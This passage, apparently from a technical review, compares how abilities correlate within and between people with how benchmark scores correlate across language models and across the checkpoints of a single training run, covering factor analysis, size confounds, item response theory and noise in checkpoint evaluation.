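Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared within-person and between-person correlations in six samples, using data on moods, psychiatric symptoms and heart measurements. They calculated each correlation for every person, across occasions, and for every occasion, across people. The average within-person and between-person correlations disagreed in five of nine comparisons. For example, depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 across people but at an average of 0.40 within them, with individual values from −0.11 to 0.89.

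In the raw data, correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as from one group sample to the next. That ratio depends on how many people were tested. All the group samples for depressed mood and worry consisted of the same 78 people on different occasions, so the standard deviation of 0.08 across those samples is mostly sampling error, and with more people it would have been smaller and the ratio larger. Comparing the individual correlations with their own sampling error is more informative. Their standard deviation was 0.22, about three times what chance would produce with some 130 independent reports per person, and it barely changed when Fisher and colleagues removed the dependence of each report on earlier ones, so the individual differences are real.

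Lundh describes a similar result for personality. Studies across people usually find five broad personality factors, but when Molenaar and Campbell analysed repeated questionnaires from single individuals, they found two, three or four, depending on the person.

### Whether abilities change together over years

Neither COGITO nor Fisher's samples show how abilities develop over a long time. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019), in *Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood*, combined 22 data sets on more than 30,000 adults to find out whether people who decline faster than others in one ability also decline faster in the rest. Suppose person $m$ has a score on task $j$ at time $t$ of

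$$x_{mjt} = a_{mj} + s_{mj}t + e_{mjt},$$

where $a_{mj}$ is the starting level, $s_{mj}$ the person's rate of change and $e_{mjt}$ noise. Two abilities are coupled if their rates of change, $s_{mj}$ and $s_{mk}$, correlate across people.

Coupling differs from a correlation within one person. If everybody lost one point a year in both memory and speed, each person's two scores would fall together, but there would be no coupling, because everyone would decline at the same rate. The meta-analysis left out studies that reported only within-person correlations.

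On average, 60% of the variation in rates of change was shared across abilities. The share rose from about 45% at age 35 to about 70% at 85, and it stayed near 60% in studies that had carefully controlled for dementia. Results had varied widely between individual studies. In the Berlin Aging Study, one factor accounted for 60% of the variance in declines over 13 years, whereas in the Einstein Aging Studies, changes in memory, speed and fluency correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33.

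The general factor of change resembled the ordinary general factor, but the similarity is easy to overstate. Tucker-Drob and colleagues report a congruence coefficient of 0.98 between the two sets of loadings and a correlation of 0.49. Congruence is calculated like a correlation but without subtracting the averages first, so it is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. For example, loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a congruence of 0.97 with the same loadings in reverse order, although their correlation is −1. The correlation of 0.49 is better evidence on whether the tasks that depend most on general intelligence also share most in general decline, and it shows a moderate relationship.

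The correlation between people's levels of two abilities can overstate or understate how closely those abilities change together. Tucker-Drob and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive and sensory abilities overlapped strongly across people of different ages, but their rates of change were much less related. Verbal knowledge and perceptual speed, by contrast, diverged across people of different ages but changed together. A correlation between adults' levels may also remain from childhood influences that ended long ago, such as schooling that improved many abilities at once.

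If the noise in the two tasks is unrelated, the covariance between people's scores at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_j,a_k) + t\left[\mathrm{Cov}(a_j,s_k)+\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,a_k)\right] + t^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_j,s_k).$$

As $t$ grows, the last term matters more, so people's scores increasingly reflect how they have changed since the beginning. In language models, that term is nearly the only one, because every run starts at chance and there are no real differences in $a$. A finished model's score is chance plus everything it has gained, so coupled change across runs, measured from step 0, is almost the same as the correlation between their final scores. Coupled change would provide new information only if researchers measured it over part of training, such as the second half.

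Declines in different abilities can be strongly correlated without having a single underlying cause. Tucker-Drob and colleagues point out that many independent biological processes could each affect a wide range of abilities and together produce one general dimension of decline.

### How a general factor can grow without a general cause

Van der Maas and others proposed the mutualism model in 2006. As Schmiedek and colleagues summarise it, positive influences among cognitive processes can produce positive correlations across cognitive tests (a positive manifold) and a general factor without any common cause.

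A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a person has nine abilities, and ability $j$ stops growing at the level

$$x_j = k_j + m\sum_{i \neq j} x_i,$$

where $k_j$ is the level it would have reached alone and $m$ is how much it gains from each unit of every other ability. Let the nine values of $k$ vary independently across people with equal variance, so that no common cause links them. Solving the nine equations together gives

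$$x_j = \frac{1}{1+m}\left(k_j + c\sum_{i=1}^{9} k_i\right), \qquad c = \frac{m}{1-8m}.$$

The sum over all nine $k$ values appears in every ability, so each pair of abilities now has a correlation of

$$r = \frac{2c+9c^2}{1+2c+9c^2}.$$

If $m$ is 0, so is $r$. If $m$ is 0.08, then $c$ is 0.22 and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.47. A factor analysis would then find a general factor with equal loadings on all nine abilities.

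Under mutualism, the correlations take time to develop. If all abilities start at zero and grow towards limits that depend on the current levels of the others, they barely affect one another at first and are almost uncorrelated across people. A temporary gain in one ability also has only a small and delayed effect on the others. Mutualism could therefore explain a strong general factor across adults and a weak one across days within the same adult. A common cause that differs between people but hardly changes from day to day, such as a genetic difference, could also explain this pattern, and COGITO can't distinguish between the two explanations.

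### Which of these designs a training run resembles

A series of checkpoints is most like a long study of one child, tested repeatedly from before starting school until adulthood. In both, scores start near the minimum and most of the change is lasting improvement. COGITO followed adults whose abilities had already developed, and Tucker-Drob's group excluded studies of anyone under 18, so their results are only a partial guide to what to expect from checkpoints.

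COGITO is the better guide to the later part of a run, when scores change slowly and departures from the trend are easier to see. It suggests that a general factor would look strong in raw scores but much weaker after detrending, and that some abilities might no longer be part of it. An equation that predicts one benchmark from others across finished models might then fail to predict which checkpoints do unusually well for their run. Models don't have moods or task preferences, which are one likely reason why the structure of abilities differs from person to person, but changes in the training text, such as a switch to code-heavy data, could have a similar effect.

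Fisher's group found large individual differences, which is a reason to examine several training runs before describing how capabilities correlate within "a model". Runs that differ only in seed should vary less than people do, because they have so much in common. Researchers would have to compare the variation between runs with the sampling error of each run's correlation, which is large when neighbouring checkpoints are so similar.

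Testing for coupled change requires many runs, because a single run has only one rate of change per task. The results from ageing adults suggest that a run that improves unusually fast at one task over some stretch of training should also improve fast at others. This expectation is weaker than the one about detrended scores, because it applies a finding about decline to growth.

If capabilities help one another develop, as they would under mutualism, a run that gets ahead on one task should get ahead on others at later checkpoints, and correlations across seeds should strengthen during training. Rising correlations would be weak evidence by themselves, because scores close to chance can't correlate much whatever the cause. A delay between gains on different tasks would be stronger evidence, provided the tests were sensitive enough to detect both gains when they occurred.

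## How capabilities correlate across different models

We need to know how scores correlate across models to judge whether one training run resembles models in general. Since 2023, researchers have collected benchmark scores for dozens to thousands of finished models and looked for a few underlying dimensions that could explain them. Nearly all of these studies find that models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on the others. Part of this pattern arises because the samples include models of very different sizes and ages.

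### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark collection. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Their factor analysis produced three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. The fit was poor, as expected with so few models, at 0.70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The factors also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there may be a weak general factor above the three.

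Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). The sample included GPT-3 models and instruction-tuned counterparts of the same sizes, so these correlations come closer than the others to showing what training does to one model.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models. According to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they could not fit factors from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They then found an acceptable fit with a general factor and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variance in scores. Model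 size explained about a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components instead of factors to analyse 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%, so three numbers per model can reconstruct most of its benchmark scores. All the benchmarks contribute to the first component, while the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar first component across twelve benchmarks. It explained 78.3% of the variance for 27 base models and 70.8% for 26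 chat models.

### Results from 2026

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks. Across those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. This is the largest share in recent work, but it comes from one of the smallest samples. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once new ones appear, so the newest models tend to drop out of samples like this.

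*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a much larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks. It found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that also tracks proprietary models of undisclosed size, so it is hard to check how much of the factor is due to size.

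Correlations also depend on the choice of tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on visual puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but a general factor from ten standard benchmarks may not cover tasks that look very different.

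### Why models are not a random sample of individuals

Psychologists try to sample people independently from a population, but many models come from the same developer. In Burnell and colleagues' sample of 29 models, nine came from OpenAI, eight from Cohere and four from AI21 Labs. Models from one developer often share training text, architecture and engineering practices. Different developers also train on overlapping internet text, and some models, such as the Phi models in Ruan's sample, are trained on text generated by other models. A correlation across models may therefore reflect what a few developers did rather than how capabilities depend on one another.

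Such groups also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but the whole leaderboard covered only 64 architectures. The weakest correlation between two tasks was 0.11, which is statistically significant with 4,395 independent models. If the sample were only as informative as 64 independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant.

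Correlations are also higher in any sample that spans several years because, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Developers work towards the popular benchmarks, and scores on several of them can rise together when one company puts effort into them all.

Some selection effects instead weaken correlations. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If they judge by a total score, models that are bad at everything are never released, so capabilities correlate less among the released models than they would among all models.

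### How size alone can make all scores correlate

Suppose each of ten scores rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Each score also has its own random variation, with a standard deviation of 5 points, that is unrelated to size and to the other scores. If $V$ is the variance of the logarithm (base 10) of model size in the sample, any two scores correlate at

$$r = \frac{100V}{100V + 25}.$$

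With equal correlations among $K$ tasks, the first principal component explains a share of $(1+(K-1)r)/K$. The result depends heavily on which models a researcher includes:

| Sizes in the sample, evenly spread on a log scale | Correlation of any two scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 500 billion parameters | 0.75 | 78% |
| 7 to 70 billion parameters | 0.25 | 33% |
| All the same size | 0 | 10% |

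The models in Burnell's sample had between 0.41 and 530 billion parameters, so the widest range in the table is realistic. That range gives a first component about as large as those Ruan's and Ren's groups found, even though only size links the ten abilities in this example. When all the models are the same size, the general component disappears and each of the ten tasks accounts for 10% of the variance. The share of variance a component explains therefore depends as much on which models are sampled as on their capabilities.

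Real scores depend less strictly on size than this. Kearns fitted a curve to each of 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks, and found that the number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variance. If size were the only thing the subtasks had in common, the correlation between any two would be roughly the square root of the product of their shares of explained variance, so it could not exceed about 0.52. The average correlation was actually 0.64. Size therefore contributes a good deal to the correlations in this sample but can't account for all of them.

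### What remains after controlling for size or date

One way to remove the effect of size is a partial correlation, which measures how two scores are related after subtracting what each owes to a third variable $z$:

$$r_{jk\cdot z} = \frac{r_{jk} - r_{jz}r_{kz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jz}^2)(1-r_{kz}^2)}}.$$

Burnell and colleagues report how each of their three factors correlates with the logarithm of model size (0.70 for comprehension, 0.49 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning), so readers can calculate the correlations between the factors with model size held constant. Kearns subtracted fitted curves from the scores and correlated the residuals. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept the residuals, which is the counterpart, across models, of removing the trend from a single training run.

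| Study | Quantity | Controlled for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Correlation of comprehension and reasoning | Size | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Correlation of comprehension and language modelling | Size | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Correlation of language modelling and reasoning | Size | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Kearns | Average correlation of 19 subtasks | Size | 0.64 | 0.48 |
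| Krakauer | Share of first component, 5 benchmarks, 19 models | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer | Share of first component, 4 benchmarks, 22 models | Release date | 93% | 81% |

In Burnell's data, size may explain most of the relation between the three factors. After controlling for size, none of the correlations between them is distinguishable from zero, although with 29 models only correlations above about 0.37 could be distinguished from zero. In the larger samples, substantial correlations remain in Kearns's data after controlling for size, and the first component stays dominant in Krakauer's after controlling for date.

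Kearns nevertheless concludes that a general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the results don't fully support this. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, but size accounted for only 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built a model that included size and also stretched the scores near chance and near 100%, where they have little room to move. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor seems to have depended more on the scale of the scores than on model size. A dominant factor in an analysis of checkpoints could also depend on the scale of the scores.

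Neither control is complete. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on nearly twenty times as many tokens as the Pythia model of about that size. Some of the remaining 0.48 in Kearns's data could come from such differences. Krakauer's control for date does not remove differences in size, because developers release small and large models at the same time. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to control for both date and size.

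Whether researchers should control for size depends on what they want to know. If larger models are better at everything because size increases some general capability, then subtracting the effect of size also subtracts part of that capability. But the control makes sense for a comparison with a single run, because a run's parameter count never changes. Raw correlations within a run should be compared with correlations across models that are the same size but had different amounts of training. Detrended correlations within a run should be compared with correlations across models that are the same size and had the same amount of training.

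Krakauer also argues that the general component has weakened. It explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks across seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% across seven models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, reasoning that models released within a few months of one another have no time trend to inflate their correlations. But the earlier period lasted about a year, twice as long as the later one, and scores on the MATH benchmark were rising by 34 points a year, so a time trend could have inflated the earlier correlations more. The samples are also so small that a true correlation of 0.8 can easily be measured as anything from 0.1 to 0.97. Specialisation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

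Krakauer removed the general component and found negative correlations in seven of ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce this result, so it is not enough to support the related claim that capabilities trade off against one another underneath the general component. When all $K$ tasks have nearly equal weights on a component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so a model above average on some tasks has to be below average on others. If the remaining variances are equal, the average correlation is then $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.25 for five tasks. The positive correlations that remained are more informative, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. Removing a general component from a series of checkpoints will create the same negative correlations.

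### A prediction for the checkpoints of one run

Ruan's group proposed more than a description of finished models. They suggested that all families share the same few capability dimensions and differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. If $S_m$ is the position of model $m$ on those dimensions and $C_m$ is the computation used to train it, then for a model in family $f$

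$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f,$$

and each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the entries of $S_m$. The vector $\theta_f$ gives the direction and speed at which the family moves as computation grows, and $\nu_f$ gives its starting position. A family trained mostly on code could move further towards programming than others do, but still within the shared dimensions.

The evidence for this equation is that the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation within each family ($R^2$ above 0.9). This test is fairly easy to pass because the families average fewer than four models each, and a straight line often fits three or four rising points well.

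A training run would provide many more points. Training computation is approximately $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Within a run, $N$ is constant and $D$ grows, so if the equation also holds for unfinished models, the position at checkpoint $t$ is

$$S_t \approx \theta_f \log D_t + \text{constant}.$$

The checkpoints should then move in a straight line, in the same direction that leads from the family's smaller models to its larger ones. Taken literally, the equation also predicts that two models from one family will have the same capabilities if they were trained with equal computation. For example, Pythia-12B at step 12,000, after about 25 billion tokens (a twelfth of its training), should have the same benchmark profile as the fully trained Pythia-1B, which used the same amount of computation.

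This strict version could easily fail for reasons that have little to do with the shared dimensions. At step 12,000 the larger model's learning rate is still high. In standard scaling laws, parameters and tokens affect prediction error separately, so equal computation doesn't guarantee equal error. A weaker version requires only that the shared dimensions account for a checkpoint's scores, wherever the checkpoint falls on them. To test it, researchers could estimate the dimensions from finished models, reconstruct each checkpoint's scores from its position on them, and check whether the errors are larger than those for finished models left out of the estimate. They would have to exclude checkpoints at which most scores are still at chance.

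Even the weaker version needs a demanding standard, because any run in which every score rises will move mostly along a general component. Suppose ten scores each gain a random amount between 0 and 40 points, independently of one another. If the general component weights all ten equally, it will capture a little over three quarters of the squared movement on average. Two more components would capture two ninths of the rest by chance, bringing the total to a little over 80%, so a figure of 80% for a real run would be no better than chance. The three components in Ruan's data captured about 97% of the variation among finished models. A figure close to that for the checkpoints of one run would be real support for shared dimensions.

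The prediction is most likely to fail for tasks that all finished models have mastered but that a training run learns at different times. If every finished model scores about the same on two tasks, no shared dimension separates the tasks, and a checkpoint that has learned only one of them will lie outside the space.

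## How capabilities correlate across the checkpoints of one run

If Ruan's group is right, the checkpoints of one run should move along the same few dimensions that separate finished models. Testing this requires scores that mean the same thing at the start of a run as at the end. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. For a test item $j$ it requires

$$P(u_{jt} = 1 \mid \theta_t = \theta) = P_j(\theta) \quad \text{for every checkpoint } t,$$

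where $u_{jt}$ is 1 if checkpoint $t$ answers the item correctly and $\theta_t$ is the checkpoint's capability. The chance of a correct answer may depend on how capable the checkpoint is, but not on how far along it is in training. When the condition fails, two scores can rise together simply because both tests have started to work.

### Guessing, answer formats and ceilings

Early checkpoints mostly score near chance on multiple-choice tests. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports scores on eleven benchmarks for a fully open model with 7 billion parameters. Six of the seven multiple-choice scores, averaged over the first five checkpoints (40 to 70 billion tokens of training), were within 1.5 points of chance. Score differences between checkpoints at that stage are mostly noise, so they can't show how capabilities are related.

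Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, use a common adjustment called chance-normalised accuracy:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

Chance-adjusted accuracy is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, which makes tests with two and four answer options comparable. The adjustment only shifts and stretches each score, so it doesn't change any correlation, and researchers still have to leave out checkpoints that score at chance.

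A checkpoint may also fail a question because it can't follow the answer format. The ZGCM team had its checkpoints write out their responses, so a score at chance could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it couldn't answer in the required format. Su and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options.

The testing procedure still matters late in training. At the end of general pretraining, the ZGCM model scored about 60% on MMLU when tested directly, but 44% after a brief round of fine-tuning that the team used to track its progress. A series of scores that switched procedures would show a change of about 15 points unrelated to pretraining.

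Near the top of the scale, accuracy may stop rising while the model is still improving. Hofmann and colleagues found this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short text. Over the last 30% of training, accuracy on 500 random items fluctuated around one level, while an estimate that accounted for each item's difficulty kept rising. Correlating HellaSwag accuracy with another score over that stretch would probably show no relation, even if both capabilities were improving.

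### Noise, learning rates and training text

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jumps in score between neighbouring checkpoints to two sources. The weights themselves fluctuate, so a checkpoint may be unusually good or bad for its stage of training. The test also adds noise, particularly when the model writes only one answer to each problem, because that answer may be right or wrong by chance. To reduce the first kind of noise, they average the weights of the last few checkpoints and test the merged model. To reduce the second, they generate several answers to each problem and use Pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

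Kendall's $\tau$ measures steadiness by how often the later of two checkpoints has the higher score. If that happens in a share $s$ of all pairs, $\tau$ is $2s - 1$. On the MATH benchmark, $\tau$ was 0.07 for single checkpoints, so the later one was ahead in only 54% of pairs. Merging four checkpoints raised $\tau$ to 0.39, or 70% of pairs. On RACE, a reading test, merging raised it from 0.24 to 0.75, but on MMLU it fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.20. These results come from single runs and are uncertain. In a separate experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, using both methods raised $\tau$ on the programming test HumanEval from 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.57) to 0.49 (0 to 0.89).

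How much merging helps depends on whether neighbouring checkpoints have independent noise. If the noise in $N$ checkpoints has variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average has a noise variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\bar\rho\right].$$

Merging five checkpoints removes 80% of the noise variance if their noise is independent, but only 40% if the average pairwise correlation of that noise, $\bar\rho$, is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that their checkpoints, billions of tokens apart, are nearly independent, but they don't report $\bar\rho$.

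Merging also creates a problem for correlating scores, because neighbouring merged models share checkpoints. If each merged model combines the last five checkpoints, two neighbours have four in common, and the noise in their weights has a correlation of 0.8 even if the original noise was independent. The curve looks smoother but contains no more independent observations than before. Researchers can avoid this by merging groups of checkpoints that don't overlap.

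Pass@$k$ measures whether the model can ever solve a problem rather than how reliably it does so. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a Pass@16 of 97%, so the score reaches its ceiling early. It also isn't always less noisy. Wang and colleagues generated exactly 16 answers per problem, so for Pass@16 each problem counts as either solved or not. If the model is right 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct, so the result is close to a coin toss. The share of correct answers among the same 16 would vary much less.

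The learning rate also affects scores. Averaging recent checkpoints has roughly the same effect as lowering the learning rate at the end of training, and in one example from Wang and colleagues, the averaged model scored higher than every checkpoint that went into it. So if the learning rate falls sharply near the end of a run, many scores may jump at once, and that alone would make them correlate.

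Even the order of the training text can raise some scores while lowering others. The ZGCM team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same mixture for 10 billion tokens each. One received the text in random order, while the other received ordinary prose from simple to complex, with code and mathematics mixed in separately. The second model was better at predicting code and mathematical text but slightly worse at predicting the text of three general benchmarks, including MMLU. The team cautions that the size of the difference on code is unreliable because the two evaluations used different samples. The order of the text, like a late switch to code-heavy data, could therefore make code and general knowledge correlate negatively within a run.

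### Placing checkpoints on a scale built from other models

Item response theory offers a way to deal with ceilings and with the different difficulty of test items. Hofmann and colleagues use a standard version, in which the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

The model's ability is $\theta_i$ and the item's difficulty is $b_j$. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the probability rises around that point. If the model's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the probability is 88% with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% with a discrimination of 0.5.

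Fluid Benchmarking estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 finished models, separately for each benchmark. The researchers left out the six models they planned to test and any close relatives, so the scale doesn't depend on the runs it is meant to measure.

To test a checkpoint, they keep the item parameters fixed and estimate only its ability. The program starts with the same item every time and updates the estimate after each answer. It then selects the unused item with the highest Fisher information,

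$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, p_j(\theta)\,[1 - p_j(\theta)],$$

which measures how much the answer would narrow down the ability. The information is greatest when difficulty matches ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 then provides 16 times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5. After a wrong answer the next item is usually easier, and after a correct one it is usually harder. The test stops after a set number of items.

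Hofmann and colleagues compared this method with accuracy on random items. To assess validity, they paired ARC Challenge with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. They then measured how far a checkpoint's estimated rank on one test in a pair was from its rank by accuracy on the other. To assess noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a series of scores and divided by the net change from the first checkpoint to the last. This ratio, the total variation, is about 1 for a series that only rises. The table gives averages over the six runs, with 100 items per test. Lower values are better.

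| Benchmark | Rank distance, accuracy | Rank distance, Fluid Benchmarking | Total variation, accuracy | Total variation, ability from random items | Total variation, Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 21.9 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 20.5 | 10.7 | 49.7 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| HellaSwag | 12.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 12.4 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
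| GSM8K | – | – | 22.2 | 28.9 | 9.1 |
| TruthfulQA | – | – | 18.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 |

Most of the improvement in validity comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in noise comes from choosing suitable items. When items were chosen at random, ability estimates were noisier than accuracy on three of the six benchmarks.

The fall in total variation from 49.7 to 6.3 on MMLU probably overstates the gain. Total variation is divided by the net change in score over a run, so it becomes very large when a model ends with almost the same score it started with, and a few such runs can dominate the average. This would explain why full-benchmark accuracy had an average total variation of 23.8, compared with 10.2 for 500 random items, although using more items should not add noise. The rank correlation between scores and checkpoint order avoids this problem. On MMLU it rose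 from 0.51 to 0.67. Averaged over all benchmarks, it was 0.85 for full-benchmark accuracy and 0.88 for Fluid Benchmarking with 500 items, a much smaller difference.

### Whether item difficulties carry over into a run

These results show that item parameters from finished models are useful for tracking a run, but not that they are correct for it. An ability estimate can rise smoothly and predict a related benchmark even if some items are much harder for an unfinished model than for a finished one. Hofmann and colleagues didn't estimate difficulties from the checkpoints of one run and compare them with those from the 102 models. Because adaptive testing gives different items to different checkpoints, comparing the checkpoints depends on those difficulties being right.

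The assumption is weakest at the two ends of the scale. At the low end, the formula above lets the probability of a correct answer fall to zero, but a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. A guessing checkpoint still receives an ability estimate, but that estimate reflects the guessing rate and the easiest items available. At the high end, items that none of the 102 models solved all have the same maximum difficulty, so they can't separate stronger models.

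Amber's accuracy fell during training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. But when Hofmann and colleagues placed all six benchmarks on a single scale, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the statistical model gave more weight to TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. So they went back to separate scales. A general factor estimated across language models could hide a similar decline in any run.

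Su and colleagues came closer to testing whether item difficulties stay the same. They scored each benchmark item with eight 4-billion-parameter models, each trained on web text from a different year. They separated items whose predictability varied a lot from year to year from those whose predictability was stable, then measured accuracy on both groups throughout six training runs. Accuracy on the two groups was similar at the earliest checkpoints, but by the end it was higher on the variable items in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points after chance normalisation.

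This could happen even if every item's difficulty were constant. If the variable items are easier, accuracy on them will be higher as soon as the model stops guessing. After Su and colleagues controlled for several measures of difficulty, the final gap shrank to 1.4 points and was positive in only 22 of the 36 comparisons. The growth of the model's preference for the correct answer late in training is a more direct sign of changing difficulty. Among items of similar difficulty for the 4-billion-parameter models, this preference grew faster on both ARC benchmarks and MMLU if the correct answer itself varied from year to year. A model may thus improve at different rates on items that appear equally hard in tests of finished models, which is a reason to check item parameters before carrying them over.

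In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimated item parameters from checkpoints as well as finished models. They used 6,612 checkpoints from DataDecide, a collection of small models trained on 25 mixtures of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run provided 6 to 30 checkpoints. They used models trained on five randomly chosen mixtures to estimate the item parameters of 37,682 questions, then used 50 questions per benchmark to estimate the ability of models trained on the other 20 mixtures.

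The method uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which carries more information than whether the answer was right. In tests on held-out mixtures, abilities estimated from the easier half of a benchmark predicted performance on the harder half well. This supports using one ability scale for models of different sizes trained on different text, but it only indirectly supports using that scale within a run, because the models covered a 250-fold range of sizes.

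Truong and colleagues mainly aimed to predict which text mixture would work best for a 1-billion-parameter model. Their method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. They attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination. Hofmann's group, however, got its steadiest ability estimates from HellaSwag, using models of 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. The two studies used HellaSwag for different purposes and scored it differently, but the contrast suggests that researchers should check how informative a benchmark is for the run they want to study.

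Truong and colleagues also correlated the abilities estimated from different benchmarks. The correlation between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge was 0.99, and most other pairs were also highly correlated, with BoolQ the main exception. These correlations are across models that differ in size and training text, so they don't show whether two abilities change together within a run.

### Which scores rise together and which rise apart

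*ZGCM-1* has one of the more detailed published records of a single run. The team tested 54 checkpoints between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens, using the same settings each time and no fine-tuning. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over windows of five checkpoints. The last column gives the share of the total gain made by the third window.

| Benchmark | 0.04–0.07 trillion | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | 3.67–4.18 trillion | Gain by 2.5 trillion |
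|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92% |
| OpenBookQA | 24.8 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 88% |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.0 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 93% |
| HumanEval | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 76% |
| GSM8K | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 96% |
| Minerva Math | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 82% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 76% |
| ARC Challenge | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 88% |
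| HellaSwag | 24.6 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 86% |
| PIQA | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 76% |
| WinoGrande | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 84% |

Every score rose from the first window to the last, but at different times. Between 1.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens, GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, gained 18 points while WinoGrande stayed flat. Their window averages still have a correlation of 0.94 because both rose so much overall.

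The table only partly fits the team's description of knowledge and commonsense scores levelling off while code and harder mathematics kept improving. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, made as large a share of its gain after 2.5 trillion tokens as the code test HumanEval. GSM8K scores had almost stopped rising by then, but GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in similar problems, gained another 14.8 points. That gain is only about seven questions, because the team used 50 questions each for GSM-Symbolic, Minerva Math and OpenBookQA.

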